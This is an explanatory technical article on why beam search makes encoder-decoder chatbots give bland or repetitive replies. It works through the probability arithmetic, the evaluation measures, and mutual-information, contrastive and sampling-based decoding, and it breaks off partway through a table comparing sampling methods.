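# Bland and looping replies from beam search in encoder-decoder chatbots, and the methods that trade diversity against fluency

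## How an encoder-decoder chatbot chooses a reply, and how it fails

An encoder-decoder chatbot is a neural network that reads a message and then writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The design, also called sequence-to-sequence or seq2seq, came to chatbots from machine translation in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots mostly followed hand-written rules or copied stored replies. An encoder-decoder model instead learns from millions of recorded exchanges which words tend to follow which messages, and it can answer questions that are not in its data.

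The network produces only probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into a reply. An obvious way to decode is to look for the most probable reply, which beam search does approximately. With beam search, these chatbots answered "I don't know" to many different messages or repeated themselves. The same networks could write livelier replies with other decoding procedures, so researchers have disagreed about whether the fault lies in the network, the search, or the goal of finding the most probable reply.

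### From a message to a probability

Two Google researchers, Vinyals and Le (2015), built the chatbot whose design later ones followed. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, they trained one version on IT helpdesk chats and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, treating each subtitle line as a reply to the one before. Subtitles do not mark who is speaking, so some of these "replies" were the same character continuing to speak.

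The encoder reads the message one token at a time, updating a vector (a long list of numbers) after each. After the last token, the vector represents the whole message. The decoder starts from this vector and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (100,000 words in the subtitle version) as the first token of the reply. The decoding procedure picks one. The decoder takes that token as its next input and computes probabilities for the second position, and the process repeats until the procedure picks a special token that marks the end of the reply. Later models let the decoder look back at individual words of the message and replaced the original recurrent networks with Transformers, but they still compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

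The probability of a complete reply is the product of these next-token probabilities. For a message $X$ and a reply $Y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the last of them the end marker,

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X).$$

If "I'm" has probability 0.3 as the first token, "fine" has 0.5 after it, and the end marker has 0.8 after that, then the reply "I'm fine" has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. Multiplying many small probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to store accurately, so the software adds their logarithms instead. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the reply. Each extra token multiplies the reply's probability by a number no greater than one, so a search that doesn't correct for length tends to favour short replies.

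Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network so as to raise the probability of each human reply in the data, given its message. In the form that *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation on chatbots, sets out, the software minimises

$$J = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X)$$

over all the message-reply pairs. During training the decoder receives the true earlier words of the human reply at each step. In conversation it has only its own earlier picks to go on.

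This kind of training aims to match how often each word follows the preceding words in the training data. Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, gives a toy example with three training sentences. Two of them begin with "i", one continuing with "am" and the other with "study", so the model that makes the data most probable gives each of those words a probability of 0.5 after "i". A neural network only approximates these frequencies. If people answer a question in fifty different ways, a well-trained network spreads its probability over all fifty. Training does not single out a best reply, so the decoding method has to choose one.

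### Greedy search, beam search and sampling

A chatbot cannot check every possible reply because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> strings of ten tokens. Kulikov and Miller (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, give this as the reason chatbots have to use approximate search.

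Greedy search is the approximation that needs the least computation. It takes the most probable token at every step and never goes back, so it can miss the most probable reply. Suppose the message is "Did you like the film?" and every reply has exactly two tokens. For the first token, the decoder gives "Not" a probability of 0.5, "Yes" 0.4 and "Parts" 0.1. After "Not", it gives "really" 0.40, "much" 0.35 and "entirely" 0.25. After "Yes", it gives "definitely" 0.9 and "mostly" 0.1. Greedy search takes "Not", then "really", giving a reply with probability 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. The most probable reply is "Yes definitely", with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

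Beam search with a beam width of 2 keeps two partial replies at every step. After the first step it holds "Not" (0.5) and "Yes" (0.4) and has dropped "Parts". It then extends both and compares all the results:

| Candidate | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes definitely | 0.4 × 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Not really | 0.5 × 0.40 | 0.200 |
| Not much | 0.5 × 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Not entirely | 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.125 |
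| Yes mostly | 0.4 × 0.10 | 0.040 |

"Yes definitely" wins with a probability of 0.36. It is also the mode, the complete reply with the highest probability, because no reply that starts with "Parts" can exceed 0.1. Greedy search missed it because "Not" was the most probable first word, even though its probability was then split among three continuations.

At each step, beam search extends every partial reply with possible next tokens, adds each new token's log-probability to the running score, and keeps the *b* highest-scoring results, where *b* is the beam width. *Teaching Machines to Converse* describes a shortcut that considers only the *b* best continuations of each partial reply. The outcome is the same, since no more than *b* can survive. A candidate that reaches the end marker moves to a list of finished replies. The search stops at a maximum length, or once it has enough finished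 replies, and returns them ranked by score as the N-best list. The chatbot normally sends the top reply. A beam width of 1 is the same as greedy search. Even a wide beam may miss the mode, because a partial reply that drops out early cannot return. Widths vary widely in the chatbot literature. Kulikov and Miller used 5, while the best-known study of bland replies used 200.

Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so in the film example it would return "Yes definitely" in 36% of runs and "Not really" in 20%. Neubig suggested it for dialogue in 2017 to keep a system from always giving the same answer to the same input.

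### Bland replies and loops

Li, Galley and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft studied bland replies in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015). They trained an encoder-decoder model on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines, ran beam search, and examined the N-best lists. Scores are average log-probabilities per token. The first four entries in each column below ranked highest, and the researchers picked the last three by hand from further down the lists.

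| "What is your name?" | Score | "How old are you?" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | −0.91 | I don't know. | −0.79 |
| I don't know! | −0.92 | I'm fine. | −1.06 |
| I don't know, sir. | −0.92 | I'm all right. | −1.17 |
| Oh, my god! | −0.97 | I'm not sure. | −1.17 |
| … | | … | |
| My name is Robert. | −1.55 | Twenty-five. | −1.64 |
| My name is John. | −1.58 | Five. | −1.66 |
| My name's John. | −1.59 | Eight. | −1.71 |

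The model could produce a name or an age, but it scored them lower. The gap is larger than it looks because it applies to every token. If "I don't know." and "My name is Robert." each count as five tokens, a difference of 0.64 per token makes the first reply about 25 times as probable as the second. The top three replies to the name question are also nearly the same sentence, so a search that returns two hundred candidates may return far fewer distinct answers.

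"I'm fine", the second-ranked reply to "How old are you?", is wrong, and it is not the second most common answer people would give. Beam search therefore ranks some replies highly because the network's probabilities are mistaken, as well as because of any preference for safe answers.

The problem persisted in larger models. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) describes Meena, an encoder-decoder chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Its developers asked a version of the model "Why do you like the ocean?" and published the top ten replies from beam search. Seven are versions of "I don't like the ocean, I love the ocean", some differing only in a comma or an exclamation mark. The other three begin by returning the question. Sampling from the same kind of model gave ten quite different replies, including one in which the speaker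 studies marine biology in Hawaii and another in which the speaker finds the beach too hot.

The other failure is the loop, repetition that continues once it has begun. Shao, Gouws and colleagues (2017), in *Generating High-Quality and Informative Conversation Responses with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, ran a large encoder-decoder model with beam search and a length penalty, a correction to the score that favours longer replies. To the question "Do you read the bible?" it replied "I don't read the bible", and followed this with "I read the bible" three times over. The reply contradicts itself and then sticks. (Oddly, the paper lists it among randomly chosen examples of replies that raters marked "Good".)

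A chatbot can also loop across a conversation, giving the same answer turn after turn. *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) separates repetition inside one reply, repetition of the chatbot's own earlier turns, and parroting of the human partner. In its beam-search baseline, repetition of earlier turns was by far the worst of these. The baseline was also bland, with replies such as "I like all kinds of music". When the researchers penalised repeated words and phrases during decoding, human ratings improved on every aspect of conversation they had asked about. They concluded that repetition was the biggest single limit on the quality of simple encoder-decoder chatbots. Repetition across turns doesn't show up in lists of single replies, so someone reading only those would probably think blandness was the main problem.

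### One generic reply against many specific ones

Much of the blandness arises because probability is divided among many specific replies, leaving each less probable than a single generic one. Suppose the generic reply "I don't know" has probability 0.02, and 400 specific replies share a probability of 0.60 equally, so that each has 0.60 / 400 = 0.0015. The remaining 0.38 is spread over other replies, none of which reaches 0.02. Together the specific replies are thirty times as probable as the generic one, but the generic one is more than thirteen times as probable as any one of them, so a search for the single most probable reply always returns it. Sampling from the same probabilities returns it 2% of the time and a specific reply 60% of the time.

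The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. A specific answer has to name something, and the probability is divided among the many things it could name and the several ways to word each one. "My name is John" and "My name's John", for example, each get only part of it. "I don't know" fits almost any question and has one standard wording, so its probability isn't divided this way. The film example showed the same effect on a small scale, where "Not" lost to "Yes" because its probability was split among its continuations.

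The calculation does not depend on any error in the network. Even if a model had learned exactly how often people give each reply, a perfect search would return "I don't know" every time it was the likeliest single sentence, although people say it only at about the rate the model has learned.

Two figures from Li and colleagues show how large the distortion can be. "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the sentences in their subtitle training data. Four stock strings made up 32% of their standard model's replies on film dialogue: "Oh my god", a remark that something is not a good idea, "I don't know", and a longer version ending "what you are talking about". The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first counts one phrase wherever it appears in a sentence and the second counts four strings, but that difference is far too small to explain a jump from under half a percent to almost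 a third.

The figure may have been 32% rather than 100% because the calculation applies to one message at a time, and some messages have a wider range of good replies than others. Li and colleagues found that their standard model gave reasonable replies to simple messages such as "How are you doing?", where a few stock answers are also the right ones, but turned to "I don't know what you are talking about" as messages became more complex. We would expect this pattern if bland replies come from probability being split over many replies.

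The calculation does not explain loops. People rarely answer a question by saying the same sentence four times, so a network that matched human frequencies perfectly would give such a reply almost no probability. Something else has to start a loop and keep it going. The calculation also does not show which remedy for blandness to choose, since changing the score, the search or the training would alter the result.

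### How researchers measure the problem

Three measures come up again and again, and they do not track the same thing.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. Over a test set of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{what came before})\right).$$

A model that always gave the true next token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1. Vinyals and Le's model reached 17 on film subtitles, compared with 28 for an older kind of model that predicts each word from the few words before it. Meena's best version reached 10.2, but on different text and with a vocabulary of 8,000 word pieces instead of 100,000 words, so the results are not directly comparable. More importantly, perplexity depends on the network and not on the decoding method, so a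 chatbot has the same perplexity whether it samples or uses beam search. A chatbot with a good score can still keep answering "I don't know". Li and colleagues chose not to use perplexity because their method deliberately departs from the standard model's probabilities.

Distinct-n is the number of different sequences of n tokens in a chatbot's replies, divided by the total number of tokens generated. If a chatbot writes "I read the bible" twice, it produces eight tokens, leaving out the full stops, but only four different words, so distinct-1 is 4/8 = 0.5. Researchers compute it over the whole set of test replies, which makes the values much smaller. The standard model of Li and colleagues, with a beam width of 200, scored 0.023 for distinct-1 and 0.107 for distinct-2 on Twitter conversations. Greedy search on the same task scored 0.032 and 0.148. On film dialogue, the standard model scored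 0.0056 for distinct-1, or about 56 different words for every 10,000 it produced. Distinct-n takes little compute and detects both stock phrases and loops, but it doesn't measure whether replies make sense, so a chatbot that strung together random dictionary words would score very high.

Researchers use human judges to assess whether replies make sense. In a pairwise human judgement, people see two replies or two conversations and pick the better one. Vinyals and Le compared their subtitle model with CleverBot, an existing rule-based chatbot, on 200 questions with four judges each, and counted a result when three of the four agreed. The judges preferred the neural model on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60, called 20 ties, and could not agree on the other 23. The neural model won clearly, although its developers admitted that it gave "simple, short, sometimes unsatisfying answers".

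The instructions given to judges affect what an evaluation measures. Li and colleagues used five judges for each of 1,000 Twitter messages, allowed ties, and told the judges to prefer replies that were more specific to the conversation. This is a reasonable test of whether a method reduces blandness, but weaker evidence of whether people would like talking to the chatbot. Judging one reply at a time also hides repetition between turns, so *What makes a good conversation?* had people chat with each system for six turns before rating it, with separate questions about fluency, sense, interest and repetition.

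### Current assistants, and four views of the fault

Most current assistants have moved from the encoder-decoder design to a decoder-only one, in which a single network handles the message and the reply as one continuous text. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, attribute the change mostly to the success of the GPT models, not to any inability of the older design. In their tests, encoder-decoder models matched or beat decoder-only models on many tasks after instruction tuning. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, still recommends encoder-decoder models for some structured conversions of one text into another. Decoder-only models compute next-token probabilities in the same way as encoder-decoder models, so the arithmetic that favors generic replies applies to them too.

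Decoding has changed more. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search, and assistants usually sample. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, for instance, gives a default temperature of 1.0. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the system draws a token. A value of 1.0 leaves them unchanged, and lower values make the most probable token more likely. Values below 1.0 may cause looping, according to the guide, so the older failure has not entirely gone.

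Researchers give four competing explanations for bland and looping replies. Li and colleagues argue that the probability of a reply given the message is the wrong quantity to maximise. They propose mutual-information decoding, which favours replies that are probable given the message but not probable in general. Others argue that a chatbot should not maximise any score of this kind, but draw its replies at random from the probabilities it has learned. A third group argues that maximum-likelihood training leaves too much probability on dull or repeated text, so the data or the loss should change. The fourth explanation is that the beam lacks variety. Shao and colleagues, and Kulikov and Miller, observe that its candidates are similar to one another, so a good reply may never reach the list from which the chatbot chooses.

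## The view that the wrong score is maximised, and mutual-information decoding

Li and colleagues accept the search for the highest-scoring reply but object to the standard score, the probability of the reply given the message, because it favours a reply that is likely after this message even if it is just as likely after every other. They also wanted to count how easily someone could guess the message from the reply. "My name is John" makes the question almost obvious, while "I don't know" could follow nearly anything. Mutual information, which measures how strongly two things depend on each other, accounts for this difference. Speech-recognition researchers had used it since the 1980s.

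On this view, randomness can make replies less bland but doesn't correct the score that causes the blandness. Li and colleagues attributed the greater variety of replies from greedy search to search errors. They acknowledged that sampling has merits, but argued in a footnote that researchers should "find a proper objective and optimize it exactly" instead of adding noise to an inadequate one. Their own method did not optimize its objective exactly, because neither form of their score was usable as written.

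### Two forms of the score

For a message $X$ and a reply $Y$, the pointwise mutual information is

$$\log \frac{P(X,Y)}{P(X)\,P(Y)} = \log P(Y \mid X) - \log P(Y).$$

Here $P(Y)$ is the reply's probability across all messages, which a language model can estimate from replies alone. Li and colleagues added a weight $\lambda$ to control how heavily the score penalises replies that are common everywhere:

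$$\log P(Y \mid X) - \lambda \log P(Y).$$

This score is called MMI-antiLM. MMI stands for maximum mutual information, and "antiLM" refers to subtracting the language model's log-probability for the reply, weighted by $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the standard score, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the full mutual information.

The other form follows from Bayes' theorem, by which

$$\log P(Y) = \log P(Y \mid X) + \log P(X) - \log P(X \mid Y).$$

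Putting this into the MMI-antiLM score gives

$$(1-\lambda)\log P(Y \mid X) + \lambda \log P(X \mid Y) - \lambda \log P(X).$$

The last term depends only on the message, so it is the same for every candidate reply and cannot change their order. Without it, the score becomes MMI-bidi, short for bidirectional:

$$(1-\lambda)\log P(Y \mid X) + \lambda \log P(X \mid Y).$$

A small example shows the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose the message is "What is your name?" and, as in the earlier example, the generic reply has probability 0.02 and a specific one 0.0015. Suppose also that, across all messages, one reply in 100 is "I don't know" and one in 100,000 is "My name is John". With natural logarithms, the MMI-antiLM scores are:

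| $\lambda$ | "I don't know" | "My name is John" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.91 | −6.50 | Generic |
| 0.25 | −2.76 | −3.62 | Generic |
| 0.5 | −1.61 | −0.75 | Specific |
| 1 | 0.69 | 5.01 | Specific |

The order of the two replies flips at about $\lambda = 0.375$. "I don't know" is 13 times as probable as the other reply after this message, but it is also 1,000 times as common overall, so a moderate penalty on overall frequency cancels its advantage.

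MMI-bidi gives the same ranking. If one message in 1,000 is "What is your name?", then by Bayes' theorem the probability of that message is 0.15 given "My name is John" and 0.002 given "I don't know". At $\lambda = 0.5$ the two replies score −4.20 and −5.06. Both scores are 3.45 lower than under MMI-antiLM, and the gap between them is still 0.86.

The two forms match exactly only if all the probabilities are consistent with one another. Probabilities from separately trained networks may not satisfy Bayes' theorem, so in practice the two forms can rank replies differently. Li and colleagues trained the networks by maximum likelihood and applied mutual information only when choosing a reply, which let them change $\lambda$ without retraining.

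### Why each form needs a workaround

MMI-antiLM penalises fluent text as well as generic text, since a language model gives high probability to both. If the example also included the garbled candidate "Name John my is", with a probability of $10^{-9}$ given the message and $10^{-14}$ overall, that candidate would score −4.61 and rank last at $\lambda = 0.5$, but score 11.51 and rank first by a wide margin at $\lambda = 1$.

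Li and colleagues expected any $\lambda$ below 1 to prevent ungrammatical replies, because the first term should lower their score more than the second raises it. Decoding still produced them. A plausible reason is that networks estimate the probabilities of very rare strings badly, and the score depends on the difference between two such estimates.

Their workaround penalises only the first $K$ tokens:

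$$\log P(Y \mid X) - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

The penalty applies only to the first words of the reply, for two reasons. Those words largely determine the rest, so penalising them does the most to make the reply different. The influence of the message also fades as the reply grows, and ungrammatical stretches tended to appear late in long sentences. A penalty that faded smoothly worked no better than a sharp cut-off. The score also includes a bonus for each token, to offset the preference for short replies. Beam search can compute this score as it builds the reply.

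MMI-bidi has a different problem, because the backward probability $P(X \mid Y)$ needs a complete reply, but beam search compares partial ones. Li and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary beam search with a width of 200 and a maximum reply length of 20 tokens, and collected the N-best list. They used a second network, trained with messages and replies swapped, to compute the probability of the message given each candidate. They then reranked the list by a weighted sum of the forward score, the backward score and the length. This avoids most of the garbling because candidates from the standard model are mostly grammatical. However, the backward score can only choose among replies that scored well enough under the standard model to make the N-best list.

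### Results on Twitter and film dialogue

Li and colleagues tuned the weights to maximise BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short word sequences a system's output shares with human reference texts. They also reported BLEU as a result, alongside distinct-n:

| System | Twitter BLEU | Twitter distinct-2 | Film BLEU | Film distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score, beam width 200 | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.0136 |
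| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.0660 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.0303 |

On Twitter data, MMI-bidi raised BLEU by 21% and multiplied distinct-2 by 2.5. The BLEU gain comes partly from the test set, whose makers favoured relevant and interesting human replies, which share few words with dull ones.

On film dialogue, MMI-antiLM did better than MMI-bidi. (The paper prints MMI-bidi's BLEU gain as 28.2%, but its figures give 12.5%.) Li and colleagues suggest that the N-best lists for films were so conservative that reranking had little to choose from. However, *Teaching Machines to Converse*, which retells the work, gives different film BLEU scores of 7.16 for the standard score, 7.60 for MMI-antiLM and 8.26 for MMI-bidi. The film tests therefore favour mutual information over the standard score, but they don't settle which form of it is better.

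The benefit also varies with the data. In other experiments in the dissertation, mutual-information decoding raised an ordinary model's BLEU from 0.92 to 1.41 on a new set of Twitter conversations, but only from 1.60 to 1.70 on television scripts.

Human judges preferred MMI-bidi to the standard model on Twitter by 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14), on a measure where zero means no preference. This gain is modest, given that the judges were told to prefer specific replies. Their preference for MMI-bidi over an older chatbot built on statistical machine translation was larger, at 0.29, even though the older system had a higher distinct-2 of 0.351, so variety alone was evidently not enough to earn their preference.

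In a separate test without the instruction about specific replies, seven judges rated each MMI-bidi reply, and the average was 3.84 out of 5. The test included no other system, so the rating suggests that the replies were acceptable but doesn't show that they were better than the standard model's.

The sample replies are mixed because the mutual-information score removed the stock phrases without making the network better at interpreting the question. When someone mentioned a song at their parents' wedding, the standard model answered "I have no idea what you're talking about" and MMI-bidi replied "How old are they??" To "How much time do you have here?", MMI-antiLM answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." instead of "I don't know." But its top six answers to "How old are you?" include "Long", and its first answer to "What is your name?" is "Blue!"

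### Whether good replies reach the reranker

Reranking can work only if the list contains a good reply. Li and colleagues acknowledged this, but found that a shorter list did little harm. BLEU was 5.90 with a beam width of 200 and 5.76 with a width of 20, and the narrower beam still gave 173 candidates on average. (Their main table gives 5.22 for width 200, so the comparison between widths is more reliable than the values.) The variety of the candidates probably matters more than their number. In *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016), for example, reranking reached a BLEU of 2.21 with a more varied list and 1.88 with an ordinary one.

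Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, argue that reranking often comes too late, because the interesting replies have already dropped out of the beam. They brought the backward score into the search by predicting it from a partial reply. For example, given the message "what's your name" and the reply "my name is john", they trained networks to reconstruct the whole message from "my", then from "my name", and so on. During the search, they scored each new token partly on how much it helped to identify the message. Training on every partial reply multiplied the number of examples by about ten, so they trained separate networks for different lengths in parallel.

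On film subtitles, distinct-2 was 0.014 for ordinary beam search, 0.030 for reranking and 0.058 for the predicted backward score. BLEU rose in the same order, from 1.45 to 1.72 to 1.87. The predicted score's advantage over reranking was larger for long replies, which fits the argument, since good candidates have more chances to drop out of a long search. But on long replies ordinary beam search had the highest BLEU, 1.58, against 1.52 for the predicted score and 1.34 for reranking. The table gives ordinary beam search the same 1.58 on short replies, so this may be a copying error. If the long-reply figure is right, mutual information made long replies more varied but less like the human ones.

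Increasing the weight on the backward score also made the replies drift off topic. When the message was "it's an 8 symbol address", beam search and reranking both produced replies in which the speaker didn't know where it came from. With a weight of 1 on the predicted backward score, the reply was "I don't know the exact address". With a weight of 5, it was "it's a very old house in Paris", which is specific but has little to do with the message.

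*Non-Autoregressive Neural Dialogue Generation* (2020) instead uses a model that chooses the words of a reply independently of one another. This lets the backward score split into a separate term for each word, so the system can compute each term before the reply is complete.

### Adding content to the candidates

Baheti, Ritter and colleagues (2018), in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints*, keep the probability of the reply given the message and add two rewards to the score, one for covering the same topics as the message and one for being close to it in meaning. The topic reward uses a topic model that separates content words from function words such as "the" and gives most weight to content words. The meaning reward averages numerical vectors for the words, giving less weight to common words. Both rewards can be computed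 word by word, so beam search can apply them while it builds the reply.

They compared MMI-bidi reranking alone with their constraints plus MMI-bidi reranking, both with a beam width of 200, on 1,000 exchanges from films. Crowd workers rated whether each reply was plausible and whether it added new information:

| Replies | Plausible | Adds information | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMI reranking | 46% | 43% | 0.197 |
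| Constraints and MMI reranking | 45% | 53% | 0.465 |
| Human | 57% | 64% | 0.602 |

The difference in information was statistically significant, unlike the difference in plausibility. In a direct comparison, workers found the constrained reply more interesting in 56% of the 1,000 cases. For the film line "I'm Han Solo, captain of this vessel. Who's in charge then?", MMI reranking produced "I don't know sir sir", while the constrained system produced "I am Captain Kirk commander of the ship".

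These results show that reranking by mutual information can leave a chatbot quite bland. Function words and punctuation made up 85% of its output, compared with 71% for people. But the test does not show that the constraints can replace mutual information, because the winning system used both. With a beam width of 10, the constraints alone gave plausible replies 35% of the time. Adding reranking by mutual information raised this to 38%, and widening the beam to 200 raised it to 45%. Baheti and colleagues conclude that the constraints put content words into the candidates and reranking by mutual information then selects the plausible ones.

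Blandness also depends on the information the network is given. In *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2018) gave a chatbot relevant customer tips about restaurants and other businesses. They generated and reranked its replies in the same way, with a beam width of 200, a backward score and a length term. Their ordinary encoder-decoder baseline needed the backward score to avoid commonplace replies, but the models with access to the tips often did not. The standard score seems to cause less blandness when the input already points to something specific to say.

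### DialoGPT and contrastive decoding

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) applied MMI reranking to a larger model in *DialoGPT*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a decoder-only language model, on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. For each message they generated 16 candidate replies by sampling from the ten most probable tokens at each step, then kept the reply from which a backward model could best predict the message. Li and colleagues had regarded sampling as noise, but here it produced the candidates that their score ranked.

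This version dropped the forward probability from the ranking, which amounts to setting $\lambda = 1$ in MMI-bidi. In an unrestricted search, this score could favour a copy of the message, since a copy identifies it best. The model learned to repeat the message when the developers used the backward score as a training reward. Reranking reduced this risk because the sampling step had already limited the choice to replies that were reasonably likely.

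On the same 345-million-parameter model, distinct-2 rose from 26.3% with greedy search to 45.6% with reranking, while BLEU for sequences of up to four words fell from 4.56% to 3.94%. Judges found the reranked replies more relevant than the plain model's by 52% to 40%, and more informative by 54% to 41%. Judges were asked about relevance separately, so this is better evidence that specific replies also suited the conversation than the 2016 test provided. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the backward score, because the reranked version also used sampling and its replies averaged 17 tokens instead of 12. Judges also preferred the reranked replies to real human ones, which the model's developers attribute to erratic answers and unfamiliar memes in the Reddit data.

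Current language models still use this kind of subtraction, usually under the name of contrastive decoding. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, defines it as choosing the next token by a weighted difference between two sets of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In the common version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, a strong "expert" model and a weak "amateur" model score each possible token $v$:

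$$\log P_{\text{expert}}(v \mid \text{context}) - \log P_{\text{amateur}}(v \mid \text{context}).$$

The weak model has mostly learned common words and repetition, so subtracting its score removes much of the generic phrasing. Running two models roughly doubles the computation. Context-aware decoding, which the survey also covers, is even closer to MMI-antiLM because it compares a model's probabilities with and without the context.

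The old problem with grammar has also returned. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, explains that subtraction can give high probability to implausible tokens. The usual remedy is to exclude any token whose probability under the expert model is below a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is one tenth and the top token has a probability of 0.4, tokens below 0.04 are excluded. This rule lets the penalty apply throughout the reply, whereas Li and colleagues had limited it to the start.

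Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, avoid a second model. They run the language model once on an empty context, store the logits $z_{\text{prior}}$, and subtract a multiple of them at every later step. Leaving out a separate penalty for repeated words, the adjusted logits are

$$(1+\alpha)\,z_t - \alpha\,z_{\text{prior}} = (1+\alpha)\left(z_t - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,z_{\text{prior}}\right).$$

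The expression in brackets has the form of MMI-antiLM with $\lambda = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, and the factor in front sharpens the probabilities as a lower temperature would. Since $\alpha$ is at most 1, $\lambda$ never exceeds one half. The one real difference is that Li and colleagues' language model took account of the earlier words in the reply, so it penalised a word for following naturally from them. The stored logits ignore those words, so they penalise common words without directly penalising a fluent sequence. Ding and colleagues report more diverse and coherent text from current open models with about 1% more delay, though their full method also includes the repetition penalty.

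Other recent work uses the subtraction to improve accuracy, with uneven results. In *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models*, Zheng and Li (2026) use the model's own predictions, made without the most recent tokens, as the amateur, and connect the resulting score to pointwise mutual information. They also tested standard contrastive decoding on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. With a 1.7-billion-parameter amateur, its score rose from 24.8% to 32.0% on an instruction-following test and fell from 63.4% to 61.6% on a programming test, a drop well within the margin of error. With a 0.6-billion-parameter amateur, the programming score fell to 53.7%. The subtraction penalises tokens to which a weak model also gives a high probability, but these may be correct, especially in code. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) therefore applies the contrast only at tokens where the model is uncertain, which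 also saves computation.

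## The view that no score should be maximised, and decoding by sampling

Mutual-information decoding changes the score but still searches for the highest-scoring reply. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) argue that any such search leads away from human writing, because the text people write is not the text to which a language model assigns the highest probability. They propose sampling each token instead, after removing the least likely ones.

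The view that no score should be maximised applies to open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, where many continuations are acceptable. In translation, the input determines most of the output, and beam search causes less trouble. Casual conversation is also open-ended, while goal-oriented dialogue may fall somewhere in between.

They considered whether beam search was failing to find good text with an even higher probability. But they found that the model gave the tokens of human text a much lower probability, on average, than the tokens of beam-search output, so the search had not missed human text for this reason. Other text might still be both good and highly probable. They explain the result with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people avoid stating the obvious. Text in which every word is easy to predict tells the reader little. They conjecture that larger models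 trained in the same way would have the same problem.

### Why the most probable sequence can be untypical

The most likely outcome of a random process can be one that almost never occurs. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. In 100 flips, the most likely single sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. Its probability is $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sequences, and their combined probability is 8%. About 97% of runs give between 50 and 70 heads.

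Information theorists call the sequences that normally turn up the typical set. A sequence $y$ of length $T$ belongs to it if

$$\left| -\frac{1}{T}\log_2 P(y) - H \right| < \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance and $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log_2 P$ over all outcomes, weighted by how often they occur. The entropy of this coin is 0.97 per flip. A sequence with 60 heads matches it exactly, whereas 100 heads gives 0.74 and falls outside the set. As sequences get longer, the typical set comes to hold nearly all the probability, so random sampling almost always lands in it.

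The effect depends heavily on length. With five flips, all heads comes up 8% of the time, which is not surprising. Many chatbot replies are only a few tokens long, so their mode may well be something people do say, like "I don't know". A passage of 200 tokens is much closer to the 100-flip case. The coin example also doesn't show whether an untypical sequence is a bad one. A run of 100 heads is a valid result, and only tests on real models can show whether their modes read badly.

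### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

The simplest alternative to search is to sample from the model's probabilities unchanged, but most systems first adjust them in one of three ways.

Temperature sampling divides each token's logit $u_v$ by a temperature $t$ before converting the logits into probabilities:

$$P_t(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v/t)}{\sum_w \exp(u_w/t)}.$$

This is the same as raising every probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling so that they add up to one.

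The other two methods choose a set $S$ of permitted tokens, give every other token a probability of zero, and rescale the rest:

$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{w \in S} P(w)} \quad \text{for } v \in S.$$

In top-k sampling, $S$ is the $k$ most probable tokens. In nucleus sampling, also called top-p, $S$ is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability is at least $p$.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what it did on Saturday, and the reply so far is "I went to the". The next token might have these probabilities:

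| Next token | Unadjusted | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cinema | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| beach | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
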